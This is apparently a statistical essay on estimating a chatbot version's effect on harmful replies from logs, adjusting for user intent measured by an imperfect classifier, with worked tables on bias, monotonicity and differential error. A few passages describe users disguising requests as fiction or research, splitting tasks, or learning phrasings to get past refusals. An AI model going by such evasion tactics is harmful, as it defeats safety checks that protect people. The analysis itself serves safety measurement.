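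A better classifier can leave more bias. Ogburn and VanderWeele kept specificity at 75% and varied sensitivity between 60% and 100%. At 100% sensitivity, the adjusted odds ratio was 1.219, against a true value of 1.263. The bias shrank as sensitivity fell, vanished at 68%, where the two errors happened to cancel again, and grew below that. They add that in other examples bias also increases as specificity rises.

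### The effect among one version's users

For the effect among the new version's users, the adjusted estimate can be shown to lie between the crude one and the truth without assuming monotonicity. Those users' harm rate with the new version is observed, so the analyst only has to estimate what their rate would have been with the old one. An error in that estimate can't be offset by an error in the other rate.

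To estimate that rate, the analyst standardises the old version's harm rates to the new version's share of flagged conversations. In the running example this gives 234 per 100,000, between the crude 199 and the true 298. The new version's rate stays at 149 throughout, so the risk ratios are 0.75 crude, 0.64 adjusted and 0.50 true. The adjusted estimate also lies between the other two in Ogburn and VanderWeele's counterexample, where the risk ratios among the people with A = 1 are 1.24 crude, 1.55 adjusted and 2.08 true.

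The same is true of the effect among the old version's users. A developer who doubts that ill intent affects the outcome in the same direction under both versions can therefore report these two effects separately and still know whether the truth lies above or below each estimate. The guarantee still requires nondifferential errors and no other confounder.

### Checking the condition in the logs

Monotonicity concerns intent, which the logs don't record. But an analyst can use the logs to check whether flagged conversations draw more harmful replies than unflagged ones under each version. Ogburn and VanderWeele proved that if ill intent affects harmful replies in the same direction under both versions, the flag's association with harmful replies must also have the same direction under both. They thought the converse was false, which would have meant that an analyst could use data to refute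 monotonicity but never to confirm it.

Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, proved that the reverse does hold, provided the flag carries some information about intent. The reason is short. Within version a,

harm rate if flagged − harm rate if unflagged = (effect of ill intent on harm) × (P(U = 1 | A = a, W = 1) − P(U = 1 | A = a, W = 0))

The flag is equally strong evidence of ill intent under both versions, so the last bracket has the same sign under both. If the left-hand side also has the same sign under both, then so must the effect of ill intent.

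In the running example, flagged conversations receive harmful replies more often than unflagged ones under both versions, so the condition holds. In Ogburn and VanderWeele's counterexample, people with a positive record have a higher risk under A = 1 (10.3% against 2.3%) but a lower risk under A = 0 (3.5% against 9.1%), so an analyst who checked the condition would have seen it fail.

This check relies on nondifferential error. If the classifier errs more often on requests that get a harmful reply, the data can pass the check even when the adjusted estimate does not lie between the crude estimate and the truth.

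Peña showed that the check and the ordering also apply when the recorded variable is a cause of the confounder (here, intent) rather than a consequence of it. A log might record that a user arrived through a forum where people trade tricks for getting past refusals. That record would qualify if arriving from the forum affected the choice of version and the harmfulness of replies only through intent, which is a strong assumption.

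### How often the order survives without the condition

Peña also generated 10,000 random versions of the causal graph, drawing every probability in it uniformly between 0 and 1. Monotonicity held in 4,891 of them, and in all of those the adjusted risk difference lay between the crude and true ones, as the theorem requires. It also lay between them in 4,460 (87%) of the other 5,109. The adjusted estimate was usually closer to the crude one than to the truth, especially when the recorded variable was a poor measure of the confounder.

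The 87% is weak evidence about real logs. Uniform draws make ill intent as likely to be present in 90% of conversations as in 10%, and give harm rates that average 50%. Half of the simulated classifiers flag ill intent less often than they flag everything else. Few of the draws resemble real traffic, where ill intent and harmful replies are both rare and specificity is high. The proportion of monotone cases is also an artefact, since two effects with independent random signs agree half the time. Peña warns against reading much into these frequencies, because epidemiologists study systems that evolution has shaped, not random ones. Chatbot developers train models specifically to refuse ill-intended requests, so any reversal is more likely to come from that training than from chance.

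Peña went on to look for non-monotone cases in which the order is certain. Peña (2021), in *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, describes a family of them that puts no restriction at all on how the confounder affects the outcome. It does restrict the other probabilities:

- exactly half the population has the confounder;
- treatment is as common among people with the confounder as its absence is among people without it;
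- the recorded variable's sensitivity equals its specificity.

The four probabilities in the last two conditions must also all be at least 50% or all be at most 50%. Adjustment then shrinks the errors in both groups by the same proportion, so errors that cancel out before adjustment still cancel out afterward, unlike in the counterexample.

Logs of chatbot use are far from this symmetry. In the running example, 1.5% of conversations involve ill intent, the new version handles 67% of those while the old version handles 50% of the rest, and the classifier has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Peña, Balgi and colleagues show that the ordering can hold under small departures from symmetry, and they simulated departures of up to about 16% in each probability. The drop from 50% to 1.5% in the share of conversations with ill intent is much larger.

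One of their results does allow a rare confounder. It requires that the new version handle at least half of the ill-intended conversations, and that the old version handle at least as large a share of the others. Ill intent must also raise harm under the new version by at least as much as it lowers harm under the old. The crude risk difference then can't be below the true one, so a negative crude difference would establish that the new version was safer. The adjusted estimate has no such guarantee. The running example fails the traffic requirement because the old version handles only 50% of the other conversations, while the new version handles 67% of the ill-intended ones. Most early rollouts would fail it too, because the old version still handles most conversations of every kind.

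### A model version that reverses the effect of intent

Ill intent normally raises harm under any version, because people who want harmful output ask for it. This effect could reverse if developers train a new version to refuse overtly harmful requests, but it still fails well-meaning users and the harm policy covers those failures. The new version could then produce harmful replies less often for ill-intended users than for everyone else. The distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues looked for in Claude conversations are an example of harm to well-meaning users, since the person at risk may be asking for help.

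Suppose an analyst looks only at conversations about poisons and overdoses, where ill intent is far more common than in general traffic. The new version refuses nearly everyone who evidently wants to hurt another person, but it often gives dangerous reassurance to people in distress. The old version handles people in distress better but is less reliable at refusing those who want to hurt others. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80%, and its specificity on this topic is also only 80%, because a worried parent uses many of the same words as a poisoner.

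| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with ill intent (hidden) | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful replies to ill intent (hidden) | 800 (8%) | 500 (1%) |
| Other conversations (hidden) | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful replies to others (hidden) | 2,700 (3%) | 3,000 (6%) |
| All harmful replies | 3,500 (3.5%) | 3,500 (3.5%) |
| Harmful replies when flagged | 1,180 of 26,000 (4.5%) | 1,000 of 50,000 (2.0%) |
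| Harmful replies when unflagged | 2,320 of 74,000 (3.1%) | 2,500 of 50,000 (5.0%) |

The crude and true risk ratios are both 1.00, because with 30% ill intent in both groups each version would give a harmful reply 4.5% of the time. Standardising to the overall flagged share of 38% gives harmful-reply rates of 3.86% for the new version and 3.67% for the old, a ratio of 1.05. Adjustment has therefore introduced a spurious 5% increase in harm, which would be statistically significant in a large enough log.

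The analyst would notice a problem in the last two rows of the table, where the flag is associated with more harm under the old version and less under the new. The effects among each version's own users are also more informative here than the overall effect. For the new version's users, the true ratio is 0.64 and the adjusted one is 0.91, so the new version is safer for them. For the old version's users, the true ratio is 1.57 and the adjusted one is 1.21, so moving them to the new version would increase harm. Both adjusted ratios lie between the true ratio and the crude ratio of 1.00.

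The example needs a topic where ill intent is common, because a reversal hardly matters when ill intent is as rare as in the running example. If ill intent lowers harm under the new version, the harm rate among ill-intended users is between zero and the rate among everyone else. Raising their share from 1.5% to 2% can then change the new version's overall rate by no more than about 0.5% of its value. With the running example's classifier, the adjusted estimate falls outside the range between the crude estimate and the truth only if the confounding in the old version's rate is about equally small, and then all three nearly coincide. Reversals are a greater concern when analysts narrow the data to sensitive topics or to conversations already selected by another filter.

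Analysing each kind of harm separately also helps. Ill intent almost certainly raises the rate of help with violent wrongdoing under every version. The direction of its effect is much less certain for a broad category that combines such help with bad advice to people in crisis.

### What the ordering tells a developer

In the running example, the crude ratio is 0.75 and the adjusted ratio is 0.63. Under the theorem's assumptions, the adjusted ratio lies between the crude one and the truth, so the true ratio is at most 0.63 and the new version reduces harmful output by at least 37%. The theorem gives no lower limit on the true ratio, so the two estimates are equally compatible with a true ratio of 0.10 or 0.50.

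Whether adjustment raises or lowers the estimate determines whether the developer gets a lower or an upper bound on the true ratio. If the crude ratio were 0.75 and the adjusted ratio 0.90, the true ratio would be at least 0.90 and could be above 1, which would mean the new version is more harmful. This case calls for more caution than the first, even though the crude and adjusted estimates both show an improvement.

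A small change after adjustment is hard to interpret. With a specificity of 90%, adjustment would move the ratio in the running example only from 0.75 to 0.73. The bound would still be correct, but an analyst might conclude that there was little confounding, when in fact the classifier was too weak to remove it.

Analysts often adjust for recorded variables as well, such as the subscription plan. Within a single plan, the theorem holds if its conditions hold among that plan's users. For an average over plans, Ogburn and VanderWeele's extension also requires that, on every plan, ill intent affects harm in the same direction and ill-intended users favour the same version. If they favoured the new version on the paid plan and the old version on the free one, adjustment would lower the estimate on one plan and raise it on the other, and the adjusted average might not lie between the crude average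 and the true one.

The estimates above assume unlimited data. In a finite log, the bound is also subject to sampling error. With a million conversations per version, a careful analyst would replace the bound of 0.63 with the upper end of its confidence interval, 0.68. With 10,000 per version, the upper end is about 1.2, and the analyst can no longer conclude from the bound that the new version is safer.

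Sampling error can also reverse the order of the crude and adjusted estimates, which leads the analyst to infer a bound in the wrong direction. Both estimates come from the same conversations, so chance tends to move them together, and the gap between them varies less than either one. But if the flag is weak or there is little confounding, the expected gap is close to zero, and chance can still reverse their order. Resampling the conversations many times and recomputing both estimates each time shows how stable their order is.

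The check for monotonicity is more fragile because it depends on harmful replies in flagged conversations, which may be very few. Suppose a version has 100,000 conversations, 2,000 of them flagged, and the true harm rates are 50 per 100,000 among the flagged and 15 per 100,000 among the rest. The expected number of harmful replies among the flagged conversations is then one, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none, which would look like a reversal. If the effect is really reversed, with a true rate of 5 per 100,000 among the flagged, there is still a 10% chance of at least one harmful reply, which would put the observed flagged rate at 50 per 100,000 or more and hide the reversal. An analyst should therefore compute a confidence interval for the difference between flagged and unflagged harm rates under each version, and treat the condition as confirmed only if both intervals lie on the same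 side of zero.

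## Intent with several levels and classifier scores

The partial control result divides users into two groups, those with ill intent and everyone else. But people who ask a chatbot how to get into a locked phone may be curious, writing a thriller, testing a company's security, worried about a relative, or stealing phones. These groups differ in how often they get a harmful reply and in which model version they use, and ranking them by risk may give a different order from ranking them by use of the new version. For example, security testers might get harmful replies more often than ordinary users but stay with the old version because their test scripts target it. Thieves might get them more often still and prefer the new version for its abilities.

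Intent classifiers for chatbots often have three levels. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), on OpenAI's safety training, includes instructions for a model that grades the user's latest message as 0 if the intent is definitely benign, 1 if it is unclear or "dual-use", and 2 if it is definitely malicious. The middle grade describes the message rather than the person who wrote it. For example, someone who asks for code to recover an account either owns the account or doesn't. If everyone who writes an ambiguous message has either good or ill intent, then intent has only two levels, and the three grades measure it more finely. A third level of intent is necessary only if some people fall in between, such as those who probe the model's limits with no plan to use the answer.

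*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, pairs the same question with a benign motive and a malicious one. For a question about preventing network intrusions, for example, the benign asker is an IT specialist protecting an employer. Any classifier that receives only the question must give both askers the same score.

The middle level is also hard to define. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a test set that keeps the task fixed and varies only the user's apparent intent. The model that wrote its prompts frequently made the dual-use ones too malicious or too benign, and the developers discarded any set of prompts that still failed an intent check after revision. Real logs still contain such borderline messages, so a classifier will probably make more mistakes on real logs than its score on a cleaned test set suggests.

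### When adjustment makes the bias worse

Simulations by Fung and Howe suggested that partial control also works for confounders with several categories. According to Ogburn and VanderWeele, Brenner corrected this in 1993, finding that adjusting for such confounders can leave more bias than not adjusting, or can change the direction of the bias.

A variant of the running example keeps the same numbers of ill-intended conversations and the same harm rates for them, but separates security testers from ordinary users. Under the harm policy, harm depends only on the reply, so a working exploit counts as harmful even if a tester asked for it.

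| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 960,000 | 970,000 |
| Harmful replies to ordinary users | 960 (0.1%) | 485 (0.05%) |
| Security testing conversations | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful replies to testers | 1,200 (4%) | 200 (2%) |
| Malicious conversations | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful replies to malicious users | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| All harmful replies | 3,160 | 1,685 |

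The new version halves the harm rate in every group, so the true risk ratio is 0.50. The crude ratio is 0.53, which is close to the true value because two distortions almost cancel. Malicious users favour the new version, which makes it look worse, and testers favour the old version, which makes the new one look better.

Now suppose a classifier labels each conversation as ordinary, testing or malicious, and its only mistake is to label half of the malicious conversations as ordinary. Standardising by its labels gives 302 harmful replies per 100,000 for the old version and 175 for the new, a ratio of 0.58. The bias has more than doubled because standardising removed all of the distortion from testers but only part of that from malicious users, so the two no longer cancel.

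The bias can also change direction. If the old version had 40,000 tester conversations instead of 30,000, and 10,000 fewer ordinary ones, the crude ratio would be 0.47 and the adjusted ratio 0.57. The crude ratio would slightly overstate the new version's advantage, and the adjusted ratio would understate it by more. If the two versions were identical, the same traffic would give a crude ratio of 0.95 and an adjusted ratio of 1.15.

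A yes-or-no flag does worse still, even if it never makes a mistake about what it is meant to detect. These figures return to the 30,000 testers in the table:

| Adjustment | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| None (crude) | 0.53 |
| Three labels, with half of malicious conversations missed | 0.58 |
| Perfect flag for anything other than ordinary use | 0.65 |
| Perfect flag for malice alone | 0.39 |
| Intent itself (true) | 0.50 |

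The flag for anything unusual groups testers with malicious users, so the analyst compares a flagged group that is three-quarters testers under the old version with one that is two-thirds malicious users under the new. The flag for malice leaves testers among the ordinary users, where they inflate the old version's harm rate. *Bias attenuation results for dichotomization of a continuous confounder* (2022) warns of the same danger when analysts dichotomize a continuous confounder, and investigates when adjusting for the two-level variable is still always better than not adjusting.

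### Categories with no order

Peña and colleagues proved a partial control result for categories with no natural order, and it allows the categories to affect the outcome in any way at all. They illustrate it with the effect of a neighbourhood on children's maths results, where the parents' education is the confounder and their occupation is the recorded stand-in. The other requirements are severe:

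- every category of intent is equally common;
- the classifier is right equally often for every category, and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong labels;
- each category of user favours a different model version, all by the same margin, and has no preference among the rest.

The last requirement pairs each category of intent with a version, so three kinds of intent would need three versions. The requirements on intent and on the classifier together imply that all the labels are equally common, so an analyst can check the log and rule out the theorem if they are not. The theorem does not apply in the tester example, because the classifier labels more than 97% of conversations as ordinary.

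Peña and colleagues also simulated larger departures from these requirements. As the departures grew, the adjusted estimate fell outside the range between the crude and true ones more often, until the failure rate levelled off at 22%. By then, probabilities could differ from the required ones by a factor of about three. The simulated harm rates were random numbers between 0 and 100%, so the 22% is a poor guide to how often adjustment would fail in real logs.

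### Conditions for ordered intent

The guarantee is easier to recover when the levels of intent have an order, such as ordinary use, probing and malice. Harm must rise with each level of intent under both versions, or fall under both, as in the binary case. The new version's share of conversations must also rise with each level, or fall with each level. This second condition always holds when there are only two levels. It fails in the tester example because the new version handles 50% of ordinary conversations, 25% of testing conversations and 67% of malicious ones. If the log contains a third version, Peña and colleagues require that one of the two versions being compared has a share of all traffic that rises with intent and the other has a share that falls.

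A lemma in their proof shows that, under these conditions on users, adjustment cannot move the estimate past the true value, however inaccurate the classifier is, provided its errors depend only on intent. For example, if malicious users favour the new version and elicit more harm, neither the crude nor the adjusted risk ratio can be below the true one. An inaccurate classifier can still leave the adjusted ratio further above the true one than the crude ratio is, so a further condition is needed to rule that out.

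In 2013 Ogburn and VanderWeele proposed that the misclassification should be "tapered". If W is the recorded level and U the true one, the probabilities P(W = i | U = j) are tapered when they are highest at i = j and never increase as i and j move apart. This must hold both when i varies with j fixed and when j varies with i fixed. For example, a tapered classifier can label ordinary use as malicious, but no more often than it labels it as probing.

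A small example shows that tapering is slightly too weak. On some sensitive topic, 98% of conversations are probing, 1% are ordinary and 1% are malicious. The classifier is right 80% of the time at every level and splits its errors equally between the two wrong labels, which satisfies the definition. The new version handles 40% of both ordinary and probing conversations and 60% of malicious ones. It never gives ordinary users a harmful reply, and it gives probing and malicious users harmful replies at equal rates. The old version treats everyone alike, so only the new version's rate needs correcting.

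Adjusting for the label moves that rate away from the truth and makes its error about 50% larger. The error is tiny in both cases, but the theorem rules out any such increase. It still fails when small changes break the ties in the example. It fails because most conversations with the two rare labels are misclassified probing conversations. Malicious users account for 0.9% of the conversations labelled ordinary but only 0.1% of those labelled probing, so a higher label doesn't always mean a higher chance of malice. One step in Peña and colleagues' version of the proof compares products of error probabilities and needs an inequality that tapering does not guarantee.

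Zhang and Lee work instead with two ideas from the statistics of dependence. The stronger is the likelihood-ratio condition, which does supply the missing inequality. For any two levels of intent u′ > u, the ratio

P(W = w | U = u′) / P(W = w | U = u)

must never fall as w rises. In other words, a higher label must always be at least as strong evidence of the worse intent. In the example, the ratio for malice against probing is 1 for the label "ordinary", 1/8 for "probing" and 8 for "malicious". It falls before it rises, so the classifier fails.

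Regression dependence is weaker than the likelihood-ratio condition. The label is regression dependent on intent if P(W ≥ w | U = u) never falls as u rises, so worse intent shifts the whole distribution of labels upwards. Intent is regression dependent on the label if P(U ≥ u | W = w) never falls as w rises, so higher labels come with worse intent overall. The likelihood-ratio condition implies both, and both together are enough for partial control.

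The likelihood-ratio condition depends only on the classifier, but whether intent is regression dependent on the label also depends on how common each level of intent is. The 80% classifier would meet the regression-dependence condition in general traffic with 98% ordinary conversations, 1% probing and 1% malicious, but it fails on the topic where probing dominates. A developer who has checked a classifier on all traffic therefore can't assume that the guarantee holds for a single sensitive topic.

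We can see how these conditions work from an identity that holds for either version:

crude rate − adjusted rate = Cov[P(Y = 1 | A = a, W), P(A = a | W)] / P(A = a)

The covariance is between the version's harm rate at each label and its share of the traffic at that label. Suppose malicious users favour the new version and the likelihood-ratio condition holds. The new version's harm rate and share of traffic then both rise with the label, so the covariance is positive and adjustment lowers its estimated harm rate. The old version's share falls with the label, so adjustment raises its estimated harm rate, and both estimates move towards their true values.

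The log contains everything on the right-hand side, so an analyst can plot each version's harm rate and traffic share against the label. If either goes up and then down by more than chance would explain, at least one of the conditions is false. A steady rise supports the conditions but doesn't prove them.

### Raw scores, bands and thresholds

Most classifiers produce a continuous score, which the analyst can use as it is, divide into bands, or reduce to a flag with a single threshold. If intent has only two levels, the likelihood-ratio condition adds no restriction, because the analyst can always sort the score's values by how strongly each one indicates ill intent, and standardisation gives the same answer whatever order the values are in. For the same reason, the score doesn't need to be a calibrated probability.

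When intent has three or more levels, the score itself must satisfy the condition. If it does, so does any division of the score into consecutive bands, including a single threshold. The adjusted estimate then lies between the crude estimate and the truth for every such division, and splitting a band further either moves the estimate closer to the truth or leaves it unchanged. Zhang and Lee discuss a similar loss of detail in surveys that record income or age only as a range.

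To see how much the extra detail is worth, we can return to the two-level running example and suppose that its flag came from a score with four bands:

| Score band | Share of ill-intended conversations | Share of other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 60% | 0.05% |
| High | 20% | 0.95% |
| Middle | 15% | 9% |
| Low | 5% | 90% |

Flagging the top two bands gives the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (99%) as before, and an adjusted risk ratio of 0.63. Standardising by all four bands gives a ratio of 0.58, closer to the true ratio of 0.50. This reduces the share of confounding that remains from 58% to 39% without improving the classifier. Most of the gain comes from separating the highest band, where nearly everyone has ill intent, from the high band, where most people don't.

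An analyst can divide the score only so finely. Standardisation needs conversations from both versions in every band, and harmful replies are so rare that narrow bands give very noisy rates. Entering the raw score into a regression as a single linear term avoids empty bands, but it assumes a particular relationship between score and harm. If that assumption is wrong, the theorem no longer guarantees where the estimate will fall.

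### Users who disguise their purpose

Users with the most harmful intent have the most reason to disguise their requests. A curious user may ask bluntly for malware, while a practised criminal may claim to be a researcher or split the task into harmless-looking steps. If the most determined users get the lowest classifier scores, the score no longer rises with intent.

In a hypothetical set of 200,000 conversations about breaking into online accounts, half with each model version, the classifier flags most of the users who are probing but hardly any of the malicious ones.

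| | Old version | New version | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 60,000 (1% harmful) | 40,000 (0.5% harmful) | 10% |
| Probing | 30,000 (8% harmful) | 20,000 (4% harmful) | 80% |
| Malicious | 10,000 (10% harmful) | 40,000 (5% harmful) | 5% |

The users meet both conditions, since harm rises with intent under each version and the new version's share of conversations is 40%, 40% and 80% at successive levels of intent. The true risk ratio is 0.50 and the crude ratio is 0.75. Adjusting for the flag gives 0.79, which is further from the truth. The flag mainly detects probing, which is more common under the old version, so adjustment corrects for that difference but barely corrects for the difference in malicious users.

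Applying the binary theorem here would badly mislead an analyst. Flagged conversations get harmful replies more often than unflagged ones under both versions (6.7% against 2.8% for the old version, 3.5% against 2.9% for the new), so the monotonicity check passes. Adjustment raises the ratio from 0.75 to 0.79, so the theorem would imply that the true ratio is at least 0.79.

Outside knowledge about who uses each version can prevent this mistake. If the developer has good reason to believe that use of the new version rises with the level of intent, it can treat the lower estimate, 0.75, as an upper bound on the true ratio. Records of accounts that investigators have confirmed as abusive could provide some evidence for that belief. They could also show whether such accounts score lower than those of people who are merely probing, although investigators may never find the best-disguised users.

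Better training may help a classifier detect disguise. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains safety classifiers to infer the user's intent before judging a request, and one of its prompts includes a question about whether there is a hidden harmful intent or a benign context such as education. A second model scores the inferred intents by comparing them with human-written reference descriptions. But a person reading a prompt doesn't know the user's real purpose either. If a disguised request fools the annotator, it enters the training data as a benign example, so this method works best on disguises that a careful reader can recognise. Disguise may also make a harmful reply more likely, in which case the classifier's errors depend on the outcome as well as on intent.

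### Adjusting by topic in practice

Many analysts have no intent score and adjust for something coarser, such as the topic of conversation. Sharma and colleagues did this in their study of Claude conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Their screening step removed users who showed malicious intent, so vulnerability is the hidden difference between users that matters most here.

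The historical trend is based on conversations with user feedback because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. A shift in topics was an obvious possible explanation for the rise in risky conversations, which was sharpest around June 2025. In a separate sample from December 2025, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were risky, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. At those rates, moving a tenth of all traffic from software to relationships would raise the overall rate by at least 0.7 percentage points, even if the model didn't change.

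The rate also rose within the six riskiest topics, so a changing mix of topics can't fully explain the increase. But stratifying by topic does not rule out a change in the people discussing each one.

Suppose that 10% of people asking about relationships are in crisis, and that 35% of their conversations are risky, compared with 5% for everyone else. The overall rate for the topic is then 8%. If the share in crisis doubles to 20%, the rate rises to 11%, even though the model treats both groups as before. No theorem guarantees that the topic-adjusted trend is closer to the model's true effect than the raw trend is. Topics have no natural order, and people in the same topic differ in ways that affect both when they use the product and what replies they receive.

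Sharma and colleagues considered three explanations for the increase in visible vulnerability. Users may have become more willing to disclose troubles, the mix of users who leave feedback may have changed, or users' lives may have become harder. They thought this last explanation unlikely, because vulnerability across a whole population shouldn't follow a clear trend. Better models could have changed who leaves feedback, because they produce fewer basic failures to complain about.

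If the feedback explanation is right, a better model version could raise the measured rate without making any conversation riskier. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky, a rate of 5%. If a new version eliminates 200 complaints about simple mistakes, the same 50 conversations make up 6.25% of the remaining 800. Stratifying by topic removes this effect only when the lost complaints come from different topics than the risky conversations. Otherwise, the rates within the shared topics rise too.

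Adjusting for vulnerability would address the hidden difference more directly. Sharma and colleagues rated it on four levels from none to severe, and the rate of risky conversations mostly rose from one level to the next, as the ordered theorems assume. More than 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, so large errors were rare. But that figure doesn't show how often the classifier confused neighbouring levels, or whether the likelihood-ratio condition holds. If people became more willing to disclose over the period, the same person would also get a higher rating later. Because the ratings cover whole conversations, some of the vulnerability they record may be a response to what the model had already said.

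The timing can't settle the matter either, and Sharma and colleagues did not attribute the gradual rise to any particular model version. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs or acted on them, rather than just being at risk of doing so, increased in the summer of 2025 and then declined towards the end of the period.

Other changes often happen close to a release. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about chatbots, gives two examples. Anthropic announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before it released Claude 4.1 and introduced them about three weeks after. The study's window after the Gemini 2.5 release included an updated version of the model, Google's I/O conference and a change to the free tier. Usage limits mostly affect heavy users, who may be found in every topic. If they leave, an analyst who compares the weeks before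 and after a release within each topic could still mistake their departure for an effect of the model.

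## Classifier error that differs between model versions

The results so far assume that, among users with the same intent, the classifier errs at the same rate whichever version replies, so the causal graph has no arrow from A to W. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (Liu and Ghassami, 2026) states a stricter condition, that the errors are also unrelated to every other recorded characteristic.

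Such characteristics can indirectly cause the classifier's error rates to differ between versions. For example, if a classifier raises more false alarms in Portuguese than in English, and the new version launches first in Brazil, specificity will be lower under the new version. Comparing users within each language solves this, as long as the error rates within a language are the same for both versions.

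Equal error rates are most plausible when one classifier, with its weights and threshold frozen, reads only the opening message of each conversation. The model hasn't replied yet, so its behaviour in that conversation can't have affected the message. Developers can often do this afterwards by running a single classifier over the stored opening messages from both versions. This lowers sensitivity, because some people reveal what they want only later, but the partial control result still holds. With a sensitivity of 50% under both versions, the running example's adjusted ratio is 0.69, which is a poor estimate of the true 0.50 but a valid upper bound.

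Failure of the condition is hard to detect from the log alone, because a larger share of flagged conversations could mean more users with ill intent or more false alarms. If specificity under the new version fell to 97%, the classifier would flag 4.5% of that version's conversations. An analyst who still assumed the original error rates would conclude that 4.5% of its users had ill intent, when the real figure is 2%. Liu and Ghassami prove that even with nondifferential errors, the observed data don't determine the causal effect unless the analyst knows the error rates.

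### A drop in specificity under the new version

Suppose specificity falls from 99% to 97% under the new version and nothing else in the running example changes.

| | Old version | New version, specificity 99% | New version, specificity 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | 17,900 | 25,800 | 45,400 |
| With ill intent (hidden) | 8,000 (45%) | 16,000 (62%) | 16,000 (35%) |
| Harm rate if flagged | 4.52% | 3.12% | 1.79% |
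| Harm rate if unflagged | 0.120% | 0.070% | 0.071% |

The classifier now wrongly flags 19,600 more of the new version's conversations. Those conversations contain only about ten harmful replies, so they lower the harm rate among flagged conversations by more than 40%, although the model behaves as before. Standardising both versions to the overall flagged share, now 3.2%, gives 260 harmful replies per 100,000 for the old version and 125 for the new, a ratio of 0.48.

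This estimate of 0.48 is closer to the true 0.50 than the 0.63 that equal error rates would give, because two errors happen to nearly cancel. Residual confounding makes the new version look worse, and the extra false alarms make it look better. But 0.48 is below the true value, so an analyst applying the partial control result would conclude that the new version reduces harm by at least 52%, when the reduction is 50%. The overstatement grows quickly as the new version's specificity falls further. In the next table, the old version's specificity stays at 99% and sensitivity is 80% for both.

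| Specificity under the new version | Adjusted risk ratio |
|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.63 |
| 98% | 0.54 |
| 97% | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.40 |

Improving the classifier for only one version can also bias the adjusted ratio. In the first row, that ratio is 0.76, slightly further from the true value than the crude 0.75. Changes in sensitivity matter less. With specificity at 99% for both versions, the adjusted ratio is 0.69 if sensitivity falls to 60% under the new version and 0.60 if it rises to 90%.

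Unequal errors can even create a difference between identical versions. Suppose the new version is the old one under another name, and 1% of users have ill intent in both groups. There is then no confounding, and the crude ratio is correctly 1.00. If the classifier's specificity is 99% under the old name and 97% under the new one, adjusting for the flag gives 0.74, a spurious 26% reduction in harm. This happens because the adjustment compares a flagged group in which 45% of users have ill intent with one in which only 21% do.

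### Paths from the version to the flag

Classifiers that companies run as live safeguards can read more than the opening message. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that look for both harmful requests and potentially harmful replies. Using such a classifier's flag to measure intent adds a path from the model version (A) through the reply to the flag (W). Two versions might both answer a question about a software flaw harmlessly, but the one that gives more technical detail could set off more false alarms.

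Classifier error can also differ between versions because of the material each version reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger them. A version that searches the web more often would give the classifier more text that could trigger it.

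Later user messages add a path from A to W through the reply and the next message. If the new version refuses borderline requests more often, ordinary users may repeatedly rephrase their questions or argue with the refusal, and a classifier could misclassify this as an attempt to get around the rules. Specificity would then be lower for the new version. A version that asks people why they want to know could raise specificity by prompting innocent explanations.

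Users also learn how to write for a particular model, which adds a path from A through the user's text to W. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,893 people each made at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture, using a randomly assigned image generator without knowing which one they had. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the picture than people with the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of that gain, the part due to the better model alone. The other 49% came from how DALL-E 3 users had adapted their prompts to it.

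The participants in Jahani and colleagues' experiment all had the same goal, so the experiment is good evidence that a model version can change what people write while their intent stays fixed. It doesn't show how such changes affect an intent classifier, and no participant had a reason to hide anything. If a chatbot refuses blunt requests, users with harmful intent might learn to present their requests as fiction or research, which would lower the classifier's sensitivity for that version.

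Reading only opening messages doesn't prevent this, because a returning user has already learned from earlier conversations. The WildChat users whose phrasing shifted after they moved to GPT-4 are an example. An analyst could keep only each person's first conversation with a version, but that discards most of the log, and even those conversations can contain successful phrasings shared by other users. Learned phrasing also changes the replies, so some of the version's effect on harm passes through the text the classifier reads. Adjusting for the flag can remove part of that effect along with the confounding.

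### Updates to the classifier

Sometimes the classifier changes when a new model version launches. If all traffic moves to the new version and the new classifier on the launch date, the graph has a direct arrow from version (A) to flag (W). If both versions ran on the same days, the date is a common cause of version and flag, and comparing conversations from the same day removes the problem.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured how much such updates had changed Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier. It had scored a public dataset of about 100,000 prompts before September 2020, and the researchers resubmitted the same text in February 2023. They report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although their counts, 21,744 and 11,676, give a fall of 46%. Around 10,000 prompts lost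 the toxic label, while only 232 gained it.

Researchers had often reused old scores for the prompts but obtained new ones for the text models generated from them. Pozzobon and colleagues found that mixing scores this way could make models look less toxic than consistent scoring would. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd even though its text had not changed. Comparing flags from before and after a classifier update repeats this mistake.

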